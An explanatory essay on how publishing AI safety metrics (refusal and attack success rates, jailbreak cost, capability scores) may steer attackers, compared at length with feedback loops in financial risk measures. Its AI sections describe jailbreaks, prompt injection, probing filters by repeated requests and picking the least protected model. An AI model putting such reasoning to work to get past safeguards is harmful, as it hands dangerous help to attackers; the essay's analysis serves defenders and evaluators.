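# How published AI safety metrics change the attacks they measure

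## What do published AI safety metrics tell an attacker?

AI safety metrics measure how an AI model behaves when people ask it for harmful help, such as working malware or advice on making a weapon. The companies that build the largest models publish these figures with each release, and academics, testing firms and government institutes publish their own. A reader can learn from them how often a model declines harmful requests, how often deliberate attacks get past its defences, roughly how much work an attack takes, and what the model could do with its defences switched off. Regulators and customers use the figures to compare products, but people who want harmful help can also read them and may choose their target or method accordingly. A similar problem arose earlier in finance, where banks and funds that relied on the same measures of risk changed the risk by doing so.

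Here, a safeguard is any measure to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring how people use it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cybersecurity.

### The figures and who publishes them

Most of the figures appear in system cards, long documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Developers often publish new cards and amend existing ones. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two updates from October 2026, and the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records revisions on three dates in the month after release. Outside testers compare models from several companies, as in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026). Some results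 come from government bodies. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest Anthropic card has a section on testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Leaderboards also rank models, including one for safeguards run by the research organisation FAR.AI.

The simplest metric is the refusal rate, the share of test requests that a model declines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 instead reports a harmless response rate, the share of prompts where the response "did not facilitate the requested harm". A model can score well on this without refusing, by steering the user somewhere safe. The card also reports an over-refusal rate, the share of benign prompts that the model refuses. Without this second rate, a model that refused everything would look perfect. Through the API, the interface that outside programmers use to build on the model,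 Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% harmless with no over-refusals. In Anthropic's chat app, where the company's standing instructions accompany each conversation, it scored 99.53% with 0.34% over-refusals.

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result in a given test. It means little without the number of attempts the attacker gets. If a model withstands 99 of every 100 independent attempts, an attacker has a 14% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. OpenAI therefore reports some results in its system card by attacker budget. At a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in all n. The card also includes an estimate from the testing company Gray Swan for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads while working. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated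 success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Cost to jailbreak is the estimated money an attacker must spend to find a working jailbreak by a stated method. It is the least settled of the metrics. *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark from 2024, was created partly in response to the complaint that researchers computed costs and success rates in incomparable ways. Anthropic reports effort instead of money. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards for about 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak. Another, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon. A reader can convert Trajectory Labs' hours into a rough cost, but because the search failed, testers of that kind would have to spend more than that to succeed.

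Dangerous-capability scores measure what a model can do with its safeguards off. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra. Biological capabilities are harder to quantify. In an exercise from the Mythos 5.2 card, quoted by Mowshowitz, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

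These scores measure capability that the public does not get and that an attacker could gain by bypassing the safeguards. Fable and Mythos are one model with two levels of safeguards, and only users whom Anthropic has vetted get direct access to Mythos. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When a member of the public asks Fable 5.1 for something that its cyber filters flag, an older and weaker model answers on most interfaces.

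Together, the published metrics cover most of what a calculating attacker would want to know. Let p be the chance that an attack works, V the value of what it yields and c its cost. The attack is worthwhile if pV is greater than c, and the best target is the model for which pV − c is largest. Attack success rates help an attacker estimate p, capability scores help with V, and cost to jailbreak helps with c. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from FAR.AI, argues from the defender's side that a model's capability before safeguards and its compliance after them mean little unless they are considered together. In its example, which uses models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both correctly answered 70–75% of a set of questions on hazardous chemistry. GPT-4o then complied with half of the dangerous requests that the researchers built from those questions, and o1 complied with fewer than 15%.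 A regulator can use such a pair of numbers to see which model needs work, and an attacker can use it to decide which model to use.

### Refusal and robustness

A model's refusal rate and attack success rate can diverge widely. Suppose a tester sends a model 200 bluntly worded harmful requests and it declines them all, for a refusal rate of 100%. The tester then lets an automated attacker reword each request up to 20 times, and the model gives harmful help on 30 of the 200. The attack success rate at that limit is 15%.

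Anthropic's child safety results similarly show a weakness in the API versions of its models that the single-request scores alone would not reveal. Through the API, Claude Fable 5 gave a harmless response to 100% of single harmful requests, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 88% (give or take 5 points) of longer conversations in which a simulated user tried to steer it step by step towards harm. Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% on single requests and 84% on conversations through the API, and 100% on conversations in the chat app. The graders used different criteria for single requests and conversations, so the gap between the scores is only a rough measure of the weakness. Anthropic judged that the details the models gave were already available in child-protection literature.

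Attack tests also reveal differences between models that refusal rates on plain requests might not show. *A Safety Report* found that under attacks combining images and text, GPT-5.2 stayed safe in 97.24% of cases, while Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro fell to about 60% on one of the benchmarks. All three models are now old, but an attacker choosing between products would look for differences like these.

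### The score, the method and live behaviour

The scores that developers and testers publish show an attacker which target is weak. The published methods show which attacks the testers tried, and therefore which they did not. An attacker can also use the model to find out what a safeguard allows and what it blocks.

The most obvious worry is that published scores can show an attacker which targets are weakest. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, ranked models by the number of seriously harmful answers they gave to 1,000 adversarial prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 8 and GPT-4o gave 67. Even a card about one company's models contains a rough ranking. Anthropic's figures show that the bare API did worse than the chat app, and that questions about illegal drugs accounted for most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against the previous release.

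Such a score may not help an attacker much, because it covers only one layer of the defence. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra filters and monitoring that surround the model in production, and OpenAI did the same with its jailbreak tests. An attacker who chose a target by comparing models in these tables alone might also well choose the wrong one. OpenAI points out that its older models do badly on its fixed set of jailbreaks partly because the attacks in it were built to beat older models.

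Descriptions of method let an attacker work out what was not tested, although they seem at first to give away less. Anthropic names the seven languages in its harmful-request tests, gives the number of policy areas they cover (16), and lists the kinds of cyberattack in its automated tests. An untested case is not necessarily a weakness, because safeguards often carry over to cases that nobody tested. OpenAI checked for this by taking half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacking model that had played no part in training Astra, and Astra still refused at high rates.

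The narrower a safety test is, the more attacks its result leaves unmeasured. When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back on the market in July 2026, it announced that a new filter blocked one particular jailbreak "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That jailbreak had led the US government to impose export controls on the model. An attacker could conclude from the figure that this technique would now rarely work, but could learn nothing from it about other techniques. Publishers disagree about how much method to show. Scale AI withheld its breakdown of which tactics worked on which model because it "could help adversaries", and shared it privately with the developers. *JailbreakBench* put a growing collection of attack prompts online, expecting the benefit to outweigh the harm.

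Attackers can learn what a model's filters block by using the model, without any published metrics. In the web and mobile versions of Fable 5, users get a notification when a filter hands their request to a weaker model, and the API blocks such requests by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Examples were soon "proliferating online", according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic has also published a list that sorts cybersecurity work into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and states which ones its filters aim to stop. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. An attacker can compare these stated limits with what the model actually refuses.

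Anthropic sets these filters to block a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests near the line between allowed and forbidden ones, so a single refusal does not prove that a request crossed it. An attacker may still be able to work out roughly where the line is from many refusals. Anthropic evidently expects attackers to try this. In one of its system card tests, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model, learns each time whether a filter blocked it, and may go back to an earlier point to try something else. Withholding a score therefore has a limited effect, because anyone with enough time and accounts can estimate it by trying requests.

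### Who the attackers are

Time and money for trying are what most separates one attacker from another. It helps to think of four broad types.

A casual misuser wants one answer, out of anger or curiosity or for some small gain, and gives up after a few attempts. Scale AI wrote part of its test set with such people in mind, who have bad intentions but no sophisticated tactics. They are unlikely to read a system card but may well copy a trick that someone else has posted.

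A criminal business wants income, for instance from fraud or extortion, and needs a cheap method that works repeatedly. It can test several models and switch when one gets stricter. The expression pV − c describes this attacker best, though evidence is needed to establish whether criminals really choose the least protected model.

A skilled group already has expertise and wants the model to add to that expertise, ideally through a universal jailbreak. The group can search for jailbreaks for weeks and automate the search. The description of a test may be more useful to such a group than the score, because it shows which approaches the developer has already prepared for.

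A state wants intelligence, sabotage or military advantage. It can search for weaknesses for years, combine several models, or build its own. It might also steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), which *Mind the Mitigation Gap* lists as a way round safeguards. After a theft, the state can ignore the refusal rate and look only at the capability score.

These types of attacker overlap, since a skilled group can sell its method to criminals and anyone can use a method posted online. The distinctions still matter for reading the metrics, because a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work is of little use to a casual misuser, and a state gains nothing from one that yields only textbook material. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity has separate criteria for whether a technique helps experts or only novices and for how much skill with language models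 an attacker needs to use it.

### Before and after publication

Each of these figures describes a model and a set of attacks on the day of the test, and it may no longer be accurate once attackers and developers have read it. Attackers may switch to another model, kind of harm or technique. Developers patch what the test exposed and train their next model with the test in mind.

Publication can itself change a safety score. After Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI ran a new internal test of 20 more recent flaws because it feared that the model might have seen the benchmark's material during training. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks scores four things, including how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A jailbreak gets zero on that count if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and it gets full marks if it is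 already public. Posting a confidential jailbreak online would therefore raise its severity score, even if the model had not changed.

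## How did measures of financial risk end up creating risk?

Risk measures that banks adopted to limit their losses have helped cause losses. A bank estimates how much it could lose and sells some of its holdings when the estimate gets too high. If many banks hold the same assets and estimate risk in similar ways, they sell at the same time, which pushes prices down, and all of them may lose more than any expected.

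### Risk from outside and risk from within

*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) distinguishes two sources of risk. Exogenous risk comes from shocks outside the system, as when a storm hits a bridge. Endogenous risk comes from shocks that the system produces or amplifies through the reactions of the people in it. Financial markets have both, and the paper argues that endogenous risk does the greatest damage.

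Their main illustration is the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames in London. When it opened on 10 June 2000, thousands of people crowded onto it, and it soon swayed sideways so violently that some of them clung to the rails. The bridge then closed for more than 18 months. It could easily carry the weight, but walking also pushed it slightly sideways. People take about two steps a second and push to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, so the sideways push repeats about once a second, and the bridge swayed easily at that frequency.

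The engineers ignored this force for what seemed a good reason. If a thousand people walk at random, their pushes to the left and right should roughly cancel out, and the chance that all of them will fall into step is practically zero. Danielsson and Shin replied that the walkers were not independent, because they were all on the same bridge. When a gust of wind moved it, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which pushed the bridge further and made everyone adjust again. They concluded that with enough people on the bridge, walking in step was close to certain. In tests after the closure, the movement grew only slightly until there were 156 people on the bridge, then grew sharply when ten more were added.

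Later research corrected part of this account. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, reviewed reports of about 30 bridges that swayed under crowds and found little evidence that people had walked in step. They argue that where people did fall into step, the swaying caused it. Walkers who are out of step can also make a bridge sway. Suppose two people put their feet down at the same moment and their sideways pushes cancel. If the bridge then shifts to the left, one person's leg leans further from the vertical and pushes harder, while the other's straightens and pushes less. On average, the net push is in the direction the bridge is already moving.

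Each walker therefore takes away a little of the bridge's damping, its tendency to come to rest. If the bridge has damping c and each walker removes an amount s on average, the swaying starts to grow by itself once there are more than c/s people. The physicist Brian Josephson had suggested something similar in a letter four days after the bridge opened, comparing the walkers to people standing up together in a small boat.

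The corrected account suits the argument about markets better than the original, because it does not require people to coordinate or copy each other. Danielsson and Shin call risk endogenous when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings, and the corrected account still meets both conditions. Weather forecasting and roulette do not, because forecasts do not affect the rain and bets do not move the ball. Poker does, because each player's result depends on what the others do. Most risk models treated the market like roulette, with odds that a bank could estimate from enough past results. Danielsson and Shin accepted that this does little harm while traders hold different views and positions, but it goes wrong when most traders are on the same side of the market.

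### The value-at-risk loop

The most widely used measure of financial risk is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a given period. If a bank's one-day VaR is £24 million at the 99% level, it should lose less than £24 million on 99 days out of 100. The figure does not show how much it could lose on the other day. Banks usually estimate VaR from past price movements and set VaR limits for their traders. The international banking rules called the Basel regulations encouraged them to do so.

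A worked example shows how a VaR limit can cause losses. Suppose that ten banks each hold £1,000 million of the same shares, that volatility (the standard deviation of daily returns) is 1%, and that each bank has a VaR limit of £24 million. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 times the volatility times the value of the holding, so each bank's VaR is £23.3 million, just inside the limit. Every day, each bank updates its estimate of volatility by setting the new variance to 94% of the old variance plus 6% of the square of the day's return.

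Now bad news lowers the share price by 3%. Each bank's holding falls to £970 million, and the volatility estimate rises to 1.22%. VaR rises to £27.5 million even though the holding is worth less. To get back to the limit, each bank has to sell about £123 million of shares. If every £500 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, the ten banks' sales lower it by another 2.5%, which raises their volatility estimates again.

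| Day | Price change | Estimated daily volatility | Each bank's VaR before selling | Sales by all ten banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0% | 1.22% | £27.5m | £1,233m |
| 2 | −2.5% | 1.33% | £25.5m | £485m |
| 3 | −1.0% | 1.31% | £23.4m | none |

By the third day the price has fallen by 6.3%, and slightly more than half of that comes from the banks' own sales. If only one bank had followed the rule, its sales would have lowered the price by about 0.25% and the process would have stopped there. As with the bridge, a modest change in conditions can make the movements grow instead of dying out. If £250 million of sales were enough to move the price by 1%, the price would fall by 4.9% on the second day and 7.8% on the third.

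Danielsson and Shin quote *The Economist*, which warned of this danger in 2000 when it wrote that "lots of banks have similar investments and similar VaR models". They also report that British regulators used a solvency test requiring life insurers to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. The regulators suspended the test for several weeks as part of their response to the turbulence after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and weakened it in the summer of 2002 to prevent forced sales of shares.

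Japan went through a loop of this kind in 2003. According to Macrosynergy's *Quantitative easing and "VaR shocks"*, a sharp rise in volatility pushed Japanese banks over their VaR limits, and they sold government bonds. The yield on ten-year bonds, which rises when their price falls, went from 0.5% in June to 1.6% in September. Daily movements in the yield more than tripled. The selling ended when yields were high enough to attract investors who did not use VaR limits, such as pension funds and the postal savings system.

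The stock market crash of October 1987 came from an older rule with a similar effect. Many funds used portfolio insurance, which imitates a contract that pays out when prices fall by selling shares as prices drop and buying them as prices rise. About $100 billion, some 3% of the market's value, was in formal programmes of this type. Danielsson and Shin describe how the market fell by around 10% in the three days before the weekend. Under their programmes, funds should have sold about $12 billion of shares by then, but they had sold only about $4 billion. They still had the rest to sell when trading opened on Monday 19 October. One fund could have protected itself this way, but there were not enough buyers for all of them to sell at once.

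### Perceived and actual risk

The worked example starts with bad news, but it does not explain how volatile a market will be in general when traders' expectations affect volatility. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) models this. The financial institutions in the model care only about expected profit, not risk, and their one constraint is that VaR may not exceed their capital, the money they have available to absorb losses. Any volatility in the model beyond what outside news would cause must therefore come from the VaR limit, not from traders' aversion to risk.

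The volatility the institutions expect affects how much they buy or sell, which in turn affects the actual volatility. Each level of perceived risk therefore leads to a level of actual risk by a rule, or map. Equilibrium is the point where the two are equal, called a fixed point of the map.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand wrote in a summary for general readers that "market turmoil results because banks anticipate such turmoil". A much simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose that outside news causes volatility of 10%, and traders' reactions add half of whatever volatility they expect. If they expect 10%, they get 15%, so they raise their expectation. They keep raising it until it reaches 20%, where expectation and outcome agree. If they react more strongly, adding three quarters of what they expect instead of half, they settle at 40%. Volatility has doubled even though the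 outside news is the same.

In the full model, the strength of the reaction depends on how much capital the institutions have. Call their capital V, the volatility they expect s, and the volatility that outside news alone would cause N. Then:

actual volatility = N + V × s + V² × (ds/dV)

The middle term comes from gains and losses, which change how much the institutions can hold, and the last term comes from how their expectations change with their capital. If expected volatility falls steeply enough as capital grows, the last term outweighs the middle one and the market is calmer than outside news alone would make it. In the example Danielsson and colleagues plot, N is 40% a year. Well-capitalised institutions absorb shocks and keep volatility below 40%. As they lose capital, they have to sell into falling markets, and volatility climbs steeply. It returns to 40% only when they have no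 capital left and have dropped out of the market.

In the same model, the prices of unrelated assets become correlated. When institutions are short of capital, they sell whatever they hold, so assets owned by the same institutions fall together. Spreading money across several assets then gives less protection than past prices suggest.

These results are theoretical, and the parameters are illustrative rather than estimated from market data. *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004), an earlier simulation study by the same economists, found that a VaR limit lowered average prices and raised volatility. In the later model, volatility can also be lower than it would be without the institutions, as long as they have plenty of capital.

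Danger also builds up during that calm. In the model, the assets an institution can hold equal its capital divided by its VaR per pound of assets. If a bank has £40 million of capital and a VaR of 4p per pound, it can hold £1,000 million of assets, and a 4% fall in their value would wipe out its capital. If its VaR drops to 2p per pound after a quiet spell, it can hold £2,000 million, and a 2% fall would be enough. Purchases by this bank and others like it also raise prices and smooth out their movements, which lowers measured risk further.

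In the model, the danger of a rare and very large fall in prices can grow even when perceived and actual volatility are equal. Volatility describes the ordinary ups and downs of the near future, which the model's traders predict correctly, but the rare fall becomes more violent as institutions borrow more. Real banks are worse placed than these traders because they estimate risk from recent prices, which are calm in a boom. Danielsson and colleagues conclude that ordinary risk models underestimate risk in quiet times and overestimate it in a crisis. They recommend rules that make banks build up extra capital in booms, when it looks least necessary.

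### The losses of August 2007

In August 2007 the trouble reached funds that expected to be safe from market swings. Quantitative funds, or quants, use statistical models to choose their trades. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others. Selling short means borrowing a share and selling it in the hope of buying it back at a lower price. If the whole market rises or falls, the gains on one side should roughly cancel the losses on the other.

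In the week of 6 August, several of the most successful of these funds lost large sums. Newspapers reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one such day is practically impossible under a normal distribution, so his remark suggests that the funds' risk estimates were badly wrong.

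Khandani and Lo could not see what the funds held, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy that such funds might have used. Each day the strategy bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better, taking larger positions in shares that had been further from the average. If the average share rose by 1% one day, for example, the next day the strategy would sell short a share that had risen by 3% and buy an equal amount of one that had fallen by 1%. They call the strategy contrarian because it bets that the previous day's movements will reverse.

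The simulation ignored trading costs, so nobody could have earned all the profits it shows, but it was useful for detecting when funds were forced to sell. A fund that has to sell a large portfolio quickly keeps pushing the prices of the shares it holds in the same direction for hours or days, and the strategy loses money when that happens.

The strategy had also become much less profitable, which helps explain why the funds were fragile. Its average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006, as more money went into similar trades. A fund could make up for this with leverage, by taking larger positions for each dollar of its own capital. A fund with $25 million that buys $100 million of shares and sells another $100 million short has leverage of 8 to 1. Khandani and Lo worked out that the strategy needed leverage of about 8 to 1 in 2006 to match its 1998 return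 at 2 to 1, so they calculated its returns for August 2007 at both levels.

| Date in August 2007 | Strategy at 2 to 1 | Strategy at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

With 8-to-1 leverage, the strategy lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. The overall market rose on the first two of those days, so a general fall in share prices cannot explain the losses. Friday's rebound recovered most of the money, but only for funds that had kept their positions. On these figures, $100 invested on Monday morning would have been worth about $94 on Friday evening, or about $85 if the manager had halved all positions on Thursday night. Risk limits require managers to cut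 risk after heavy losses, which in this case would have made them miss part of the rebound.

Khandani and Lo's "unwind hypothesis" is that somebody sold a large market-neutral portfolio in a hurry, probably to raise cash or reduce risk after losing money on mortgages and other credit. Funds with similar portfolios then lost money, and many cut their own positions, which caused further losses. The rebound supports this hypothesis, because prices would probably have stayed where they were if the shares had really changed in value. The losses were also heaviest among medium-sized companies, whose shares were probably the most attractive to such funds because the largest companies offered too little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk.

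A year later, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades in their second paper with the main title *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* They simulated portfolios built on five well-known ways of ranking shares, such as by a company's book value relative to its share price. They also ran the contrarian strategy on price movements over five minutes instead of a day. They found signs that funds had been reducing these portfolios since July. They estimated that a short wave of selling ran from 10:45 until about 11:30 on the morning of 1 August, and a longer one from the market's opening on 6 August until about 1pm.

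The first paper dated the start of the trouble to 7 August because the daily strategy made money on the 6th. Over five-minute intervals, however, the strategy already lost money on the 6th, for the first time in the period studied. The precise times are less certain than they look because Khandani and Lo read them partly by eye from charts of simulated returns.

The second paper also considers funds that made their money by trading very frequently and standing ready to buy when others wanted to sell. They had no duty to continue. Khandani and Lo infer that some of them withdrew on 8 August, after two days of losses, just when sellers most needed buyers. Trading had already become harder. Khandani and Lo estimate that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a share's price as much as a trade of about $353,000 had on 2 July. By the end of Monday 13 August, all five portfolios were within 2% of their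 value on the morning of the 8th.

### How similar models led funds to similar portfolios

Crowding means that many investors hold the same position or use the same method, so one event hurts all of them. It is model-induced when a shared model led them to do so. The standard example is August 2007, which Khandani and Lo explain step by step.

The funds began with much the same data, the past prices and accounts of American companies. Researchers who search the same data with similar statistical tools tend to find the same patterns, such as that shares that are cheap relative to profits often do well later. Many managers also bought their risk models from the same few suppliers, including MSCI Barra and Northfield. Those models sort a share's risks into standard factors, so managers who use them to build portfolios are likely to end up exposed to some of the same factors, even if they never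 speak to each other.

Each fund could then look safe by its own calculations, because it held several hundred positions, balanced its long and short sides, and traded shares that were normally easy to sell. Suppose each of ten funds works out that it could sell everything in two days without moving prices much. Each is right as long as the others don't sell. If all ten sell at once, they need twenty days or have to accept much worse prices. A manager would have needed to know what the other nine funds held to see this risk, and funds keep that secret.

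Past data did not reveal the danger either. A risk estimate can only reflect the kinds of events in its data, and there had been no mass sale of these portfolios. The contrarian strategy was almost unaffected in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was failing. The strategy also made markets look calmer. Buying what has fallen and selling what has risen dampens price movements, which lowers measured volatility and seems to justify more leverage. Danielsson and colleagues describe this mechanism, in which perceived risk falls as positions grow.

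After that, one forced sale was enough to start a chain of losses. It lowered the prices of shares that the seller had bought and raised the prices of those it had sold short, so every fund with similar positions lost money on both. Some of these funds hit their risk limits or had to satisfy lenders, and their own forced sales caused further losses at other funds.

Funds that hold the same positions can lose money when one of them exits quickly, whether or not a shared model led them there. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with a deliberately arbitrary strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and sells short those with even ones. If several large funds followed it and one quickly closed its positions, the others would lose money. For this reason, Khandani and Lo doubt that the events of August 2007 proved quantitative investing wrong. The funds' models may have been right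 about which shares were cheap but, in this account, failed because they left out the effect of other funds using similar models.

### Rival accounts of the same week

This account rests on indirect evidence. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions, borrowing or brokers' records. They inferred a forced sale from the returns of simulated portfolios, and they repeatedly call their conclusions tentative. The simulations are good evidence that many funds reduced similar positions at about the same time, but weaker evidence about who sold first and why. They cannot show how much of the overlap in positions came from shared models.

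The main alternative explanation also assumes that many funds held the same shares, but it doesn't require a single large seller. Khandani and Lo themselves suggest that several managers may have decided separately, at the start of August, that it was prudent to borrow less while credit markets were in trouble. None of them would have realised how many others held the same shares. As on the bridge, nobody has to act first or on a large scale if everyone makes a small adjustment at about the same time.

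Analysts at the banks mostly agreed that funds had reduced their positions together, but disagreed about how foreseeable this was. Goldman Sachs's asset management arm wrote that there had been no obvious early warning signs, and found similar losses in Japan and Europe. The analyst Rothman put more of the blame on the risk models, which had not allowed for the possibility that quantitative funds had become a kind of asset in their own right and could spread losses to each other. In 2007, Khandani and Lo assumed that people in the industry understood what had happened, but by 2008 they thought that even those directly involved might not have seen the whole picture.

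The evidence suggests that measures of risk amplified the losses, but it does not show that they were the sole or original cause. The initial shock probably came from outside, from mortgages and credit. Risk limits and lenders' demands very likely made the losses worse by forcing funds to sell after prices had moved against them. The low risk figures of earlier years had also helped to justify the leverage. But competition for returns would have encouraged managers to borrow more anyway, since a fund that held back alone would have earned less than its rivals.

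### What carries over to AI

AI safety metrics can meet Danielsson and Shin's two conditions, because attackers and developers both react to what they learn about a model's safeguards, and their reactions change how often attacks succeed. In that case, an attack success rate is like a VaR figure, which describes tomorrow's risk only if other traders behave as they did before. An attack success rate also cannot reflect a method that no tester has tried, just as VaR estimates before August 2007 could not reflect a mass sale that had never happened.

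A developer whose model has withstood attack for months might also release it more widely or relax its filters, as banks took on more debt when volatility was low. Developers might crowd around the same tests, as the funds crowded around the same shares. The financial research is a reason to check for both behaviors, but showing that developers do either would take evidence from AI.

The comparison fails in other respects, most importantly in what people want. No fund manager wanted the losses of August 2007, which happened because managers tried to protect themselves. Attackers, however, want safeguards to fail and deliberately look for weaknesses. They also do not need many people acting at once or an outside shock, since one person who finds a universal jailbreak can do harm alone.

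This difference also changes the effect of a warning. Khandani and Lo expected another sudden sale to do less damage in the near future, because managers now knew how crowded their strategies were and could allow for it. A public warning that many AI models share a weakness would help developers fix it but also help attackers find it, so the result would depend on which group acted faster.

AI also has no equivalent of a market price. In August 2007 a fund could lose a tenth of its capital in a day without trading, because other people's sales changed the value of what it owned. A successful attack on one company's model does not weaken another company's. The failure spreads only if someone passes on the method, another attacker tries it on a different model, and it works there. There may still be a kind of fixed point, at which a published success rate attracts just enough attackers to make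 it true (researchers call a forecast that affects its own outcome a performative prediction). But we cannot calculate it with the formulas above, which depend on prices, capital and borrowing.

Finally, a developer can repair a safeguard. The quants could only sell or hold on, and selling made things worse for everyone who held the same positions. Blocking a jailbreak, as Anthropic did before it put Claude Fable 5 back on the market, usually makes the next attack harder. Unlike in finance, the defender's response therefore tends to weaken the feedback loop. That advantage shrinks once a company releases a model's weights, because it cannot patch the copies that other people have downloaded. A repair also cannot undo harm. Share prices recovered most of their losses within a few days in August 2007, but a developer cannot take back dangerous instructions that a model has already given to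 an attacker.

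## When does publishing a measurement make it wrong?

A measurement is self-defeating if publishing it causes behaviour that makes it, or the conclusion people draw from it, false. A published safety score can become inaccurate because attackers learn from it which methods to try, or because developers train their models to pass the test. Publishing a score can also do harm even if the score stays accurate. Attackers who read it may switch to a weaker model, and more of their attacks then succeed although neither model has changed.

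### Displacement, attacker learning and test-fitting

Displacement is the movement of attacks from a better protected target to a less protected one. Suppose a tester reports that attacks succeed 2% of the time on model A and 20% of the time on model B. If attackers then switch from A to B, both figures are still right, and repeating the tests would give the same results. But the risk to the public can rise, because more attacks now target the model on which they succeed more often.

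Publishing a score makes it wrong when attackers learn from the report and change their methods. Suppose a tester reports that 2% of attacks on model A succeed. Attackers read which methods the tester used and find another that works 15% of the time, and 30% of the attempts on A now use it. A's actual success rate is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 15%, or 5.9%, about three times the published figure. The tester could repeat the original test and still get 2%. The published score can also be too high. If the most capable attackers give up on A because of its 2% score, the less capable ones who remain may succeed less than 2% of the time.

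Developers cause test-fitting. If B's developer obtains the tester's 200 prompts and trains the model to refuse them, the success rate on those prompts might fall from 20% to 1% while the rate on new prompts of the same kind only falls to 18%. The 1% is correct for the 200 prompts but far too low for new ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They point out that a prediction can also change its own outcome without anyone manipulating a measure. If a navigation app recommends a road as the fastest, drivers fill it and slow it down. Displacement resembles the traffic case because attackers who move to B do not manipulate any score.

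Developers who react to a test do not always game it. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, separates gaming from real improvement. A student who changes school to get a better class rank is gaming the admissions system, while one who studies more becomes a better candidate. Likewise, a developer might train on the tester's prompts or might fix the weakness that the prompts exposed. A real fix also makes the published 20% wrong, but that is a good outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them. When one of these pupils graduates after getting help, the schools have achieved their goal even though the prediction was wrong.

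### A worked example of displacement

Displacement is the easiest of these effects to overlook, because every published number stays correct. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a month, divided equally between models A and B, and the success rates are again 2% for A and 20% for B. After the scores are published, attackers direct 90% of their attempts at B. Later, B's developer hardens it so that 5% of attempts on it succeed.

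| Stage | Attempts on A (2% succeed) | Attempts on B | B's success rate | Successful attacks per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 500 | 500 | 20% | 110 |
| After publication | 100 | 900 | 20% | 182 |
| After B's repair | 100 | 900 | 5% | 47 |

Publication raises the number of successful attacks by 72 a month, because 400 attempts move to the model where the success rate is 18 percentage points higher. Across both models, the share of attempts that succeed rises from 11% to 18.2%.

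The repair more than offsets this, but a weaker repair might not. With 90% of attempts going to B, B's success rate has to fall to 12% to bring the total back to 110. A developer who cut it from 20% to 12% could truthfully report a large improvement, even though the public would be no safer than before publication.

The effect of publication also depends on how long the repair takes and how long it lasts. Each month before the repair adds 72 successes, and each month after it has 63 fewer than the original 110. The repair therefore has to last 72/63, or about 1.14, times as long as it took to offset the extra successes. If B's developer needs seven weeks to harden the model, the repair must hold for eight.

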